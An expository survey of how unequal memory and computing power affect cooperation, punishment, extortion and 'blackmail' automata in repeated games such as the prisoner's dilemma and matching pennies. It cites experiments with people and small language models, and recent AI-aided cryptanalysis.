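By the folk theorem, prediction affects which agreements are possible by changing the agents' security levels. Ben-Porath showed that these levels are the same as for agents of equal memory as long as the stronger agent's advantage is less than exponential, because either agent can defend itself, or punish the other, with a random list of actions. Beyond that threshold, Neyman and Spencer find that the weaker agent's level falls to its pure value, which is the most it can secure with an action the other agent foresees. The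 stronger agent's level rises to the lowest payoff to which the weaker agent can hold an opponent that foresees its actions. In matching pennies, the levels change from 0 for both agents to −1 for the weaker and 1 for the stronger.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both levels stay at 1 however unequal the agents' memories are, so the range of agreements they can choose from doesn't change.

Other games combine cooperation with a contest. Suppose two agents can work on a joint project that pays p to each if both choose it. Otherwise they play matching pennies for a stake s, and an agent that chooses the project alone loses s to the other. The weaker agent chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

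| | Project | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project** | p, p | −s, s | −s, s |
| **Heads** | s, −s | s, −s | −s, s |
| **Tails** | s, −s | −s, s | s, −s |

When the agents have comparable memory, each can secure 0 by choosing heads or tails at random, and the other can hold it to 0 in the same way. An agent that leaves the project may win s once, but in the contest that follows it gets 0 on average instead of p. The project is therefore sustainable for any positive p.

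If the stronger agent has exponentially more memory, it can win the contest in nearly every round. Its security level is then s and the weaker agent's is −s, so the stronger agent will keep to the project only if p is at least s. But when p is at least s, neither agent would gain by leaving the project even for a single round. The difference in memory therefore eliminates all the cooperation that depended on a threat.

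If p = 1 and s = 2, both agents can average 1 when their memories are comparable. When one has exponentially more memory, the only possible long-run outcome is the contest, in which the stronger agent averages 2 and the weaker −2. The agents' total payoff falls from 2 to 0, but the stronger agent is better off, so it has no reason to want comparable memory again. If p is larger than s, the stronger agent's extra memory does not bring it more than p, because no combination of outcomes in this game gives it more.

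Cooperation can survive a smaller memory advantage. If the stronger agent has 0.1 bits of memory for each entry of the weaker agent's list, it wins at most about 0.37s per round in the contest, so any project that yields more than this is still sustainable. With p = 1 and s = 2, that limit is about 0.74, and the project survives. At 0.5 bits per entry, the stronger agent would win about 1.56 per round in the contest, and a fixed list would no longer deter it.

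All this assumes that the agents care only about long-run averages. A stronger agent that discounts the future would gain little from leaving the project if it then needed trillions of rounds to find the right guess. It would need only n rounds if it had enough memory to store a list of n sides and knew that the weaker agent was repeating such a list.

### Fresh randomness

The exponential threshold exists because the weaker agent draws its list once and then repeats it. An agent that can toss a coin in every round needs only one state to protect itself, and Neyman points out that the theory of two-agent conflict then becomes trivial. In the project-or-contest game, the project is then sustainable again for any positive p. Simulation does not help the stronger agent either if it cannot see the draws.

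Such a defence uses up random bits for as long as the contest lasts. Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Jonathan Ullman showed in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) that in games of pure conflict with a fixed number of rounds, such as repeated matching pennies, even an approximate equilibrium requires each agent to have a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds. An agent with 1,000 bits can't stay unpredictable for a million rounds against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also found games outside pure conflict that have no equilibrium in pure strategies but need only a constant number of random bits, however long they last. In the project-or-contest game, the agents need no random bits while both keep to the project.

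Neyman and Okada's *Growing Strategy Sets in Repeated Games* has a related result for a weaker agent whose memory grows during the game. If the number of strategies available to the weaker agent grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, an unlimited opponent can still hold that agent to its pure value. One new coin toss per round is enough for exponential growth, because each toss doubles the number of possible move sequences.

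### Cryptography

If the stronger agent's computing time is limited, the weaker agent can use a short secret instead of a long supply of random bits. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed, such as 256 bits, into a very long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the weaker agent keeps the seed secret and takes its moves in matching pennies from this sequence. No opponent can win more than half the rounds on average against real coin tosses, so an efficient opponent that did noticeably better against the generator would be distinguishing its output from coin tosses, which no efficient program can do.

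This protection depends on limits on the stronger agent's computing time rather than its memory. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one seed fits the weaker agent's moves. The stronger agent then has enough information to predict the remaining moves, and only the difficulty of finding the seed prevents it from doing so.

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, since recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman show that if one-way functions exist, agents with limited computing time can manage with few random bits. Without such functions, agents in games of pure conflict again need random bits in proportion to the number of rounds.

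When three or more agents interact, cryptography can also help several of them punish another. They can often punish more severely if they coordinate random moves that the target can't predict. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019) shows that memory alone allows only limited coordination, at most in proportion to the ratio between the punishers' recall and the target's. Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman, in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2014), let the punishers use public-key encryption to agree on a shared secret while the target watches. Under this assumption, they show how to efficiently compute approximate equilibria of repeated games among agents with limited computing time, a problem that earlier work had suggested was intractable.

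If the stronger agent can break the generator, the weaker agent's security level falls to its pure value. In the project-or-contest game with p less than s, the stronger agent could leave the project and average about 0 while it watches a few hundred moves. It could then work out the seed and win every round after that. The weaker agent would have no warning, because it reveals moves from its generator only once the contest has begun. With three or more agents, a target that can break the public-key encryption can read the punishers' shared secret and predict their joint punishment.

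In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They have not published their methods, and the statement does not name the affected schemes. Since the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, an agent that relied on one of these schemes was never as well hidden as its owner believed. Owners outside the two companies cannot tell exactly which schemes to avoid, so agents are now unequal in what their owners know about weak schemes as well as in computational power.

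Public-key schemes are probably more exposed than generators. A week before the statement, Cook (2026) argued in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that public-key schemes contain a lot of mathematical structure, which a new discovery could exploit. Symmetric ciphers and hash functions, from which programmers usually build generators, have much less. But AI can still help find attacks on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of the symmetric cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, and another that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use.

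Further results in November concerned lattices, the basis of much post-quantum encryption. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the new attack applies only to certain structured lattices and would need an astronomically large quantum computer. It does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless thought it would take astonishing luck for every current protocol to survive AI mathematicians unharmed.

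Nobody has proved or refuted the general assumptions behind these results. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that cryptographers rely on problems they suspect are hard because nobody has found an easy way to solve them. In October, however, OpenAI refuted one well-known hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem with n variables, takes time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation.

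| Assumption | What depends on it here | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Hiding a long series of moves behind a short seed | Unproved, not refuted |
| Secure public-key encryption exists | Secret coordination between punishers | Unproved, not refuted |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Nothing | Refuted |

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow notes that the new method gives nothing new for hard problems such as Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman. The method still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not rule out one-way functions in the usual sense. It does show that very simple functions, whose circuits grow only in proportion to the length of the seed, can be inverted in less than fully exponential time. The threshold of 2ⁿ states for automata still holds, because its proof only counts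 states and sequences.

An agent that makes a fresh private draw in every round does not depend on any of these assumptions.

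## Cooperation when both agents know the last round

In an endless game, a threat of punishment works because there is always a next round in which to carry it out. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, and both know this. In round 100, neither can threaten to punish the other later, so both defect, as they would in a single round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each agent gets 100 points instead of the 300 it would get from steady cooperation.

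In every Nash equilibrium between unlimited agents, both defect in every round. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which either agent might cooperate. That agent would gain at least 1 by defecting in that round instead. Both agents would have defected in the remaining rounds anyway, for a payoff of 1 each per round. The agent can still get at least that much by continuing to defect, so it loses nothing later. Neyman notes that the result still holds if the agents can communicate or follow a shared random signal. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for most of the game.

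### When counting is expensive

Backward induction works only if both agents can keep track of the rounds. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study agents whose computation counts against their payoffs. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives its partner's last action as an input, so it can play tit-for-tat without any memory. Storing anything, such as the round number, lowers an agent's payoff. Halpern and Pass point out that cooperation can survive even if storage lowers only one agent's payoff.

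The agent that pays is the weaker one here, and it plays tit-for-tat throughout. The stronger agent, whose memory is free, plays tit-for-tat up to round 99 and defects in round 100. With the payoffs used above, the table gives each agent's total, before any fee, if it cooperates up to a certain round and defects from then on, while its partner keeps to the arrangement:

| First round of defection | Stronger agent's total | Weaker agent's total |
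|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | **297** |
| 100 | **301** | 298 |
| 99 | 299 | 299 |
| 98 | 297 | 297 |
| 1 | 103 | 103 |

The figures in bold are the totals under the arrangement. The stronger agent can count the rounds, but it gains nothing by defecting before round 100. If it defected in round 99, an agent playing tit-for-tat would defect in round 100, and the stronger agent would get 4 + 1 = 5 in those two rounds instead of the 3 + 4 = 7 it gets by waiting until round 100.

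The stronger agent will defect in round 100, so the weaker agent could gain 2 points by defecting from round 99 on, but it would have to count the rounds. If the memory for this lowers its score by 2 points or more, counting brings no net gain. Defecting at a random time would usually lose points, because 98 of the 100 rounds are too early, and a single defection before round 99 brings 4 + 0 points over two rounds instead of 3 + 3. The weaker agent therefore keeps to tit-for-tat, and backward induction stops after its first step, the stronger agent's defection in the last round.

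If both agents paid the fee, they could play tit-for-tat to the end and get 300 points each. The stronger agent therefore gains one point from its free memory, and the weaker agent loses three, however long the game is.

Halpern and Pass let the agents discount later rounds, so even a tiny fee is enough in a long game. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the gain from defecting in rounds 99 and 100 is worth less than 0.0001 points at the start. In a short game, the same fee may be too small.

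The result depends on how the weaker agent's automaton is restricted. If the agent were penalized for each state, as in Rubinstein's model, it would drop the unused punishing state of tit-for-tat, and the stronger agent could then defect from the first round. A fixed limit on the number of states avoids this problem. While its partner cooperates, an automaton gets the same input every round, so it needs at least 99 states to defect for the first time in round 99. A weaker agent with 2 to 98 states can therefore do no better than tit-for-tat against the stronger agent's strategy.

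### Agents that can count but need their memory for something else

Neyman proved in 1985 that agents can cooperate even when they have enough memory to count the rounds. This matters because a limit of 98 states amounts to less than seven bits of memory, and cooperation would be of little interest if it required agents that limited. He showed that for any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, where T is the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in mixed strategies with average payoffs within 1/k of those from cooperation. With k = 10, both agents could have T¹⁰ states, far more than they need to count the rounds.

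Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that limiting one of the two agents is enough for cooperation, and that the limit can be much higher. Tillett states their theorem in *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for a game of T rounds. If at least one agent has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where c = ε/(6(1 + ε)), an equilibrium exists in which both agents average at least 3 − ε per round. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 36,000 states in a game of 1,000 rounds and about 4 × 10⁴⁵ in a game of 10,000 rounds.

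The agents achieve this by giving each other something to remember. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* outline the construction:

1. Each agent draws a random series of d actions, its "business card", and plays it in the first d rounds.
2. In the next d rounds, the agents even out any difference in payoff that the exchange of cards has caused.
3. Both cooperate for a long stretch.
4. Both recite a combination of the two cards, for example by cooperating wherever the cards agree and defecting wherever they differ. They then go back to step 3.

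If an agent departs from this pattern or gets the recital wrong, its partner defects for the rest of the game. During the recital, both agents play the same action in every round, so neither gets ahead of the other. They also move at the same time, so an agent that has forgotten the card cannot copy its partner.

The cards use up memory because an automaton can only remember a card by being in a different state for each card it might have seen. Suppose the cards are 10 actions long and each loop takes 100 rounds, 90 for cooperating and 10 for reciting the card. The weaker agent's partner may have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cards, and the weaker agent needs 100 states for each, one for every round of the loop. That makes about 100,000 states, plus a smaller number for the opening rounds. Suppose the weaker agent has just enough states and the game lasts for ten loops.

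This agent has a hundred times as many states as it would need to count to 1,000. But to defect at the very end after seeing a particular card, it must tell the tenth loop from the first nine. That takes about 1,000 states for this card instead of 100, and the agent has to take the extra 900 from nine other cards. The agent's owner must choose the automaton before the game, when all cards are equally likely. If the partner has the favoured card, the agent gains a point or two. If the partner has one of the nine neglected cards, the agent fails the first recital and then gets 1 instead of about 2.9 in each of the remaining 900 rounds, a loss of about 1,700 points. So it is better off remembering all the cards and not counting the loops.

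Both agents defect in about half of the recital rounds, which lowers the average payoff in this example from 3 to 2.9. Longer loops would bring the average closer to 3 but would require more states for each card.

The stronger agent may have enough states to remember every card and also count the rounds. It can then defect in the last round, as it does in the equilibrium with tit-for-tat. If it defected earlier, the weaker agent would punish it permanently, which takes only one state. The stronger agent would have reason to defect earlier only if it expected the weaker agent to do so, but the weaker agent's memory is already full, so it has no states left to count the rounds.

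### How far the result extends

Neyman later proved a general theorem, part of which appeared in 1998 in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. It covers any game between two agents and puts no limit at all on the stronger one. The weaker agent's number of states, m, must grow without bound as the game gets longer, but less than exponentially, so that (ln m)/T approaches zero. In long games there are then equilibria close to every feasible pair of payoffs that meets two conditions:

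- The weaker agent gets at least its ordinary security level.
- The stronger agent gets at least the lowest payoff to which the weaker agent can hold it with an action that the stronger agent foresees.

The condition on the stronger agent is stricter than in the folk theorem because an agent of unlimited size may foresee its partner's punishments. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is an effective punishment even when the partner foresees it, so both levels are 1. The theorem therefore allows nearly everything that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, including outcomes in which the weaker agent averages close to 3⅔ and the stronger agent little more than 1. The agent with more memory does not necessarily get most of the gain from cooperation.

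If the stronger agent's size is also less than exponential in both T and the weaker agent's size, the ordinary security levels apply to both agents. Ben-Porath found the same threshold for prediction.

Neyman thinks the cooperative equilibrium would survive if the automata could toss coins during play, even though such randomness makes memory unnecessary for defence in games like matching pennies. He adds that an agent using such an automaton can punish its partner with a fixed number of states, so his theorems would need a limit on the number of states for only one of the two agents.

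The theorem also requires that some outcome give both agents strictly more than these levels. Neyman illustrates why with the following game, in which the weaker agent chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The weaker agent can secure 1 per round by always playing Down, and no outcome gives it more. In an endless game, the agents could settle on Up and Right, which gives the stronger agent 3 and still gives the weaker agent 1. In a game of 100 rounds, the stronger agent would switch to Left in the last round to get 4 instead of 3. The weaker agent would then get 99 points, one fewer than from always playing Down, so it would not agree. Neyman states that when the stronger agent has at least 2ᵀ states, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 for each agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation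 gives the weaker agent 297 points instead of 100, even though it loses the last round.

The theorem also doesn't cover the project-or-contest game with p = 1 and s = 2, because the stronger agent's level of 2 there is already the most it can get.

### When both agents have enough memory

Once both automata are exponentially large in T, the limits make no difference, and the equilibria are those of the ordinary game with a known end. In the prisoner's dilemma, 2ᵀ − 1 states are enough to react differently to every possible history of the partner's actions. An automaton of that size can play any strategy, so if both agents have that many states, backward induction applies again and both defect throughout. The results for the prisoner's dilemma fit together like this:

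| Weaker agent's states | Stronger agent's states | Average payoffs possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to T − 2 | No limit | 3 each, apart from the last round |
| Fewer than 2^(cT), with c = ε/(6(1 + ε)) | No limit | At least 3 − ε each |
| Growing without bound, but less than exponentially in T | No limit | Close to any feasible pair above (1, 1), if T is large |
| At least 2ᵀ − 1 | At least as many | 1 each |

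Extra memory can rule out cooperation here only if it goes to the weaker agent. If that agent's owner gives it as much memory as its partner, each agent's total in a game of 100 rounds may fall from about 300 to 100. The owner therefore has a reason to limit the agent's memory and to let the other side know about the limit.

An agent may also be tempted to enlarge its automaton in secret. In the tit-for-tat arrangement, a weaker agent that could count the rounds without its partner's knowledge would get 299 points instead of 297. Yue and Mengrui call the theorem "fragile" because an agent could get more with a larger automaton (*On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, lecture slides named after Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's paper). In the business card example, the weaker agent could count the loops for every card if it had ten times as many states. The stronger agent would then have to expect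 a defection near the end and defect earlier.

Storing 2ᵀ states takes only T bits of working memory, one for each round, or 13 bytes for a game of 100 rounds. The theorem of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis guarantees an average of 2.9 only if the weaker agent has less than about 0.015 bits per round, so an agent with a kilobyte of working memory would qualify only in games of more than half a million rounds. Even a guarantee of barely more than 1 requires less than a ninth of a bit per round. Neither this theorem nor the argument from full histories covers the range between that and one bit per round. Few software agents have so little memory that a limit of this kind would make them cooperate in a game of ordinary length. A penalty for keeping count, as in Halpern and Pass's model, seems more likely to matter in practice, because it can make agents cooperate however much memory they have.

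### Limits on programs

Unlike an automaton, whose working memory is fixed, a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, has an unlimited tape to write on. Limiting the size of its program therefore does not limit its memory. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, by Chen, Tang and Wang, reports two results about limits on program size. Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that, under a certain hypothesis, limiting the size of the machines makes approximate cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2005 Lacôte showed that, in games with a known number of rounds, the agents can sustain cooperation if and only if the Kolmogorov complexity of one agent's strategy, the length of the shortest program that carries it out, is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

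Lacôte's condition again concerns only one of the two agents and compares a number of bits with the number of rounds. An agent with a short program can meet it even if it has plenty of working memory. But modern software is rarely short in this sense. One megabyte is about eight million bits, so if an agent's strategy can't be written in less than one megabyte, the game would have to last many more than eight million rounds to meet the condition.

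### Noise and the charge of artificiality

Mor and Rosenschein object in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that results about automata usually achieve cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes all its computing power. They argue that such a pattern collapses as soon as there is noise. In the business card example, a single wrong action leads to defection for the rest of the game. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the two agents get through 1,000 rounds without a mistake only about 14 percent of the time.

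The pattern must also fit the weaker agent's memory closely. If the cards are too short, the weaker agent has spare states for counting rounds. If they are too long, it cannot remember them all and will sometimes fail the recital unintentionally. The stronger agent's owner would need a good estimate of the weaker agent's size, and both owners would have to agree on the cards and loops.

Mor and Rosenschein propose a model in which computation takes up game time. The game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks. In each tick, the agents get the usual payoffs if both have chosen an action, and both get 0 if either is still calculating. An agent can check its partner's last action within one tick, but it needs longer to compare a counter with the length of the game. Both agents punish defection permanently and treat a missed move as a defection.

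In a game of 100 ticks, two such agents get 300 points each. An agent that wants to defect at the end has to stop and check the time, which takes a tick and triggers the punishment. Its best option is to cooperate for 98 ticks, check in the 99th and defect in the last, which earns it 98 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 295 points.

Mor and Rosenschein limit both agents in this way, but with these payoffs, limiting one is enough. A stronger agent that can check the time without losing any payoff would defect in the last tick and get 301. The weaker agent would get 297 if it kept to the arrangement and at most 295 if it stopped to check. The agents need no cards or recitals. The model assumes that an agent cannot arrive with a ready-made strategy for every possible length of game, because it could then pick the right one immediately without comparing anything.

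This answers the objection that the game is artificial better than the objection about noise, because permanent punishment also leaves no way to recover from a mistake. Mor and Rosenschein suggest that the game would be less vulnerable if agents could leave a partner and find a new one, but they leave the effect of noise to other work. Tit-for-tat copes somewhat better with noise. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat agents still average 2 until another mistake changes the pattern, while two agents that punish permanently average 1 from then on.

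Halpern and Pass also find the equilibria between large automata too complex to explain why people cooperate, and offer tit-for-tat with a penalty for using memory as a simpler account. They propose to test it by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If people then behave differently, remembering the round probably takes effort. For software agents, the number of remaining rounds may be part of the input they receive before each move. The weaker agent could then time its defection without storing anything, and the memory penalty would no longer support cooperation.

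## When the more predictable agent sets the terms

Neyman's theorem allows outcomes in which the weaker agent gets nearly all of the gain from cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect them. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989) gives one for infinitely repeated games. In their model, the stronger agent has no computational limits, while the weaker agent must play through a finite automaton that is connected, meaning that its partner can always bring it from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat is connected, but permanent punishment is not, because nothing the partner does will bring it back to cooperation.

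### A reply that the weaker agent can count on

Against connected automata, the unlimited agent has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other, whichever automaton it meets. The agent tries different actions until it has learnt how the automaton responds, then plays the best reply. Learning may take a very large number of rounds, but these do not affect its long-run average payoff. Because the automaton is connected, no mistake made while learning can permanently prevent the agent from playing the best reply.

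Without this condition, no strategy is best against every automaton. An agent has to defect at least once to exploit an automaton that always cooperates, but if the automaton punishes defection permanently, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call automata that punish this way "vengeful". They extend the result to all finite automata by allowing a grace period and requiring the agent to do only as well as other strategies that make the same moves during that period.

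A dominant strategy can put the stronger agent at a disadvantage because it makes that agent's behaviour easy to foresee. The weaker agent's owner knows that the partner will end up playing the best reply to whatever automaton it meets, so the owner can look for an automaton whose best reply suits the owner. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. In the terms used earlier, the weaker agent is the leader and commits to a whole automaton. Michael Kearns and co-authors found that leaders who commit to an algorithm for a repeated game can often do much better on average than leaders who commit in a single round.

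### A blackmail machine with four states

The following automaton for the prisoner's dilemma gets 3½ per round from a partner that replies as well as it can:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | defect | 1 | 3 |

As long as the partner cooperates, the machine alternates between cooperating and defecting. After any defection by the partner, it defects until the partner has cooperated twice in a row, and then starts again. The partner's best long-run reply is to stay on whichever of the machine's five loops has the highest average payoff:

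| What the partner keeps doing | States in the loop | Partner's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 1, 2 | (3 + 0)/2 = 1½ | (3 + 4)/2 = 3½ |
| Defects when the machine cooperates, then cooperates twice | 1, 3, 4 | (4 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1⅓ | (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2⅔ |
| Cooperates once, defects once, then cooperates twice | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (3 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 | (3 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3 |
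| Defects in every round | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates and defects in turn while the machine punishes | 3, 4 | (0 + 1)/2 = ½ | (4 + 1)/2 = 2½ |

The tempting deviation is the second one, which earns the partner 4 points every third round and nothing in the other two. That averages 1⅓ per round, so the partner does best to cooperate in every round, even though the machine defects in half of them. With only one punishing state, the same deviation would average (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and the blackmail would fail.

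A larger machine can get more. Suppose an eight-state machine repeats the sequence cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect, defect, and requires its partner to cooperate for three rounds after a defection. The partner still does best by cooperating in every round, which gives it an average of 1.2 and the machine 3.6. The limit for machines of this type is 3⅔, the same as in the folk theorem.

The owner must know the partner's payoffs fairly well. If the partner got 5 instead of 4 from defecting against a cooperator, the tempting deviation would average 1⅔ per round, more than the partner would get by complying. The four-state machine would then get 2⅔ per round, less than the 3 its owner could have had with tit-for-tat.

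The stronger agent's strategy is dominant in the sense that it does at least as well as any other against every automaton, but other strategies may do equally well against the automaton it actually meets. Blackmail is therefore one equilibrium among many, though it is the natural one to expect if the stronger agent's owner simply builds the agent to get the highest payoff from any partner.

### Games in which there is nothing to withhold

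Blackmail does not work in games of pure conflict. According to Gilboa and Samet, the unlimited agent can push the weaker agent's long-run payoff in these games down to its security level, whichever finite automaton the weaker agent uses. That level is the pure value (−1 in matching pennies), because the stronger agent learns to predict the automaton. Ben-Porath's result protecting the weaker agent does not apply here, because it requires a limit on the stronger agent's memory.

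Fortnow and Whang explain the difference by what the weaker agent can offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stronger agent can get up to 4 in a round when its partner cooperates and at most 1 when its partner defects, so the weaker agent can reward or punish it. In matching pennies, an agent that predicts the other's move gets 1 whichever side the other shows, so the weaker agent has no reward to withhold.

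The same is true of the project-or-contest game when the project yields less than the stake. When the project yields more, the weaker agent can withhold something valuable, but it gains nothing from blackmail because the joint project already gives it the highest payoff in the game.

### Extortion with a memory of one round

The four-state machine is deterministic and relies on a threat. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found programs that remember only the last round and enforce a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 4.

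Let x and y be the program's and the partner's payoffs in the last round. Let c be 1 if the program cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected. The program cooperates in the next round with probability

c + φ[(x − 1) − χ(y − 1)].

The number χ is the extortion factor, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, the program is:

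| Last round (program, partner) | x − 1 | y − 1 | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Program cooperated, partner defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Program defected, partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove with determinants that this fixes the relation between the average payoffs, but there is a shorter argument. The term with φ is the expected change in the program's cooperation from one round to the next. Cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever, so the long-run average of this change must be zero. The bracket therefore averages zero too, which means that

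program's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1).

The program gains χ times as much as its partner does above the payoff for mutual defection. The partner does best by cooperating in every round. If it does so when χ = 3, the program averages about 3.73 and the partner about 1.91. As χ increases, the program's average rises toward 4⅓ and the partner's falls toward 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so the partner's reason to cooperate disappears.

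With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, a factor of 5 produces the same split as the four-state machine, 3½ to 1½. One very simple program that achieves this defects if the partner defected in the last round, and tosses a coin between cooperating and defecting if the partner cooperated. Each time the partner cooperates, the partner gives up 1 point in that round and gains a 50 percent chance of 3 points in the next, for an average net gain of half a point. The program gains 3 points from the partner's cooperation and gives up half a point on average by returning it, for a net gain of 2½.

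Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that starts by always defecting and adjusts its strategy in small steps that raise its own payoff. Against a program with an extortion factor of 5, the partner ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they show and in many others, although they did not prove that it always would. Such a partner can escape the bad terms only by getting the program's owner to change the program, and Press and Dyson note that resistance is futile if the owner has left the program unattended.

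### How people responded to extortion

People often still resist. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0, a tenth of Press and Dyson's numbers. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a computer.

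Two of the programs were extortionate, the stronger with a factor of 3 and the milder with a factor of 1½. The other two were generous. They also tied the payoffs together, but measured them from the payoff for mutual cooperation, so that when payoffs fell below that level, the program lost more than the student. Against all four programs, students would have earned most by always cooperating.

| Program | Students | Program's average per round | Students' average per round |
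|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 | lower than the program's |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 | higher than the program's |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 | €0.280 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. If the students had cooperated fully, strong extortion would have earned about €0.37 per round. But they cooperated with the extortionate programs in only 34 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated.

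This refusal cost both sides money. When a student cooperated in 10 percent fewer rounds, the student lost about €0.011 per round and the strong extortioner lost €0.029, a ratio of 2.6. The formula predicts a ratio equal to the extortion factor, which was 3 here. More than half of the students reported afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues consider it less likely that the students had too little time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complex and gave similar incentives.

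However, time and knowledge of the opponent seem to matter. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once they had learnt how the program behaved, they cooperated with extortionate and generous programs at similar rates. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. This fits the view that people refuse to cooperate partly to change the other side's behaviour, which makes sense against a person but not against a fixed program.

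Rewards and power also affect whether extortion between people lasts. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), a bonus for the player with the higher final score kept extortion going. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that people with more power than their partners quickly began to exploit them and gained from it.

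Language models do not yet behave consistently like the follower in the theory. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had five small open-weight models play 30-round games against the same four types of program. Under extortion, the three models trained to reason before answering mostly ended up near mutual defection. Their written reasoning often considered only the current round's payoff, which is always higher for defecting. A reminder to think about the whole game made one of them, Qwen3-8B, cooperate more steadily with generous programs, but its cooperation under extortion still collapsed quickly. The two models not trained to reason hardly distinguished between the programs, and one of them, Llama, cooperated more with the extortionate ones. The blackmail machine would therefore have done badly against some of these models, though the results may not carry over to much more capable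 ones.

### The fixed agent leads

In all these cases, the agent that does not change sets the terms for the agent that adapts. The weaker agent leads in Gilboa and Samet's model because its automaton is fixed while the stronger agent adapts to it. A stronger agent that ran the same four-state machine and left it unchanged would get 3½ against a weaker agent that adapts well.

Littman and Stone (2001) point out in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* that an agent that plays a best response assumes its own behaviour has no effect on its opponent's strategy. In Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, simple programs that learned in this way played 30,000 rounds against leaders with fixed strategies. One game was chicken, in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3½ and the other gets 1½. A leader that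 always defected averaged 3.4 over the last 5,000 rounds, whereas learners playing one another averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. But two such leaders did badly against each other, so an owner has to consider whether the other side has already committed.

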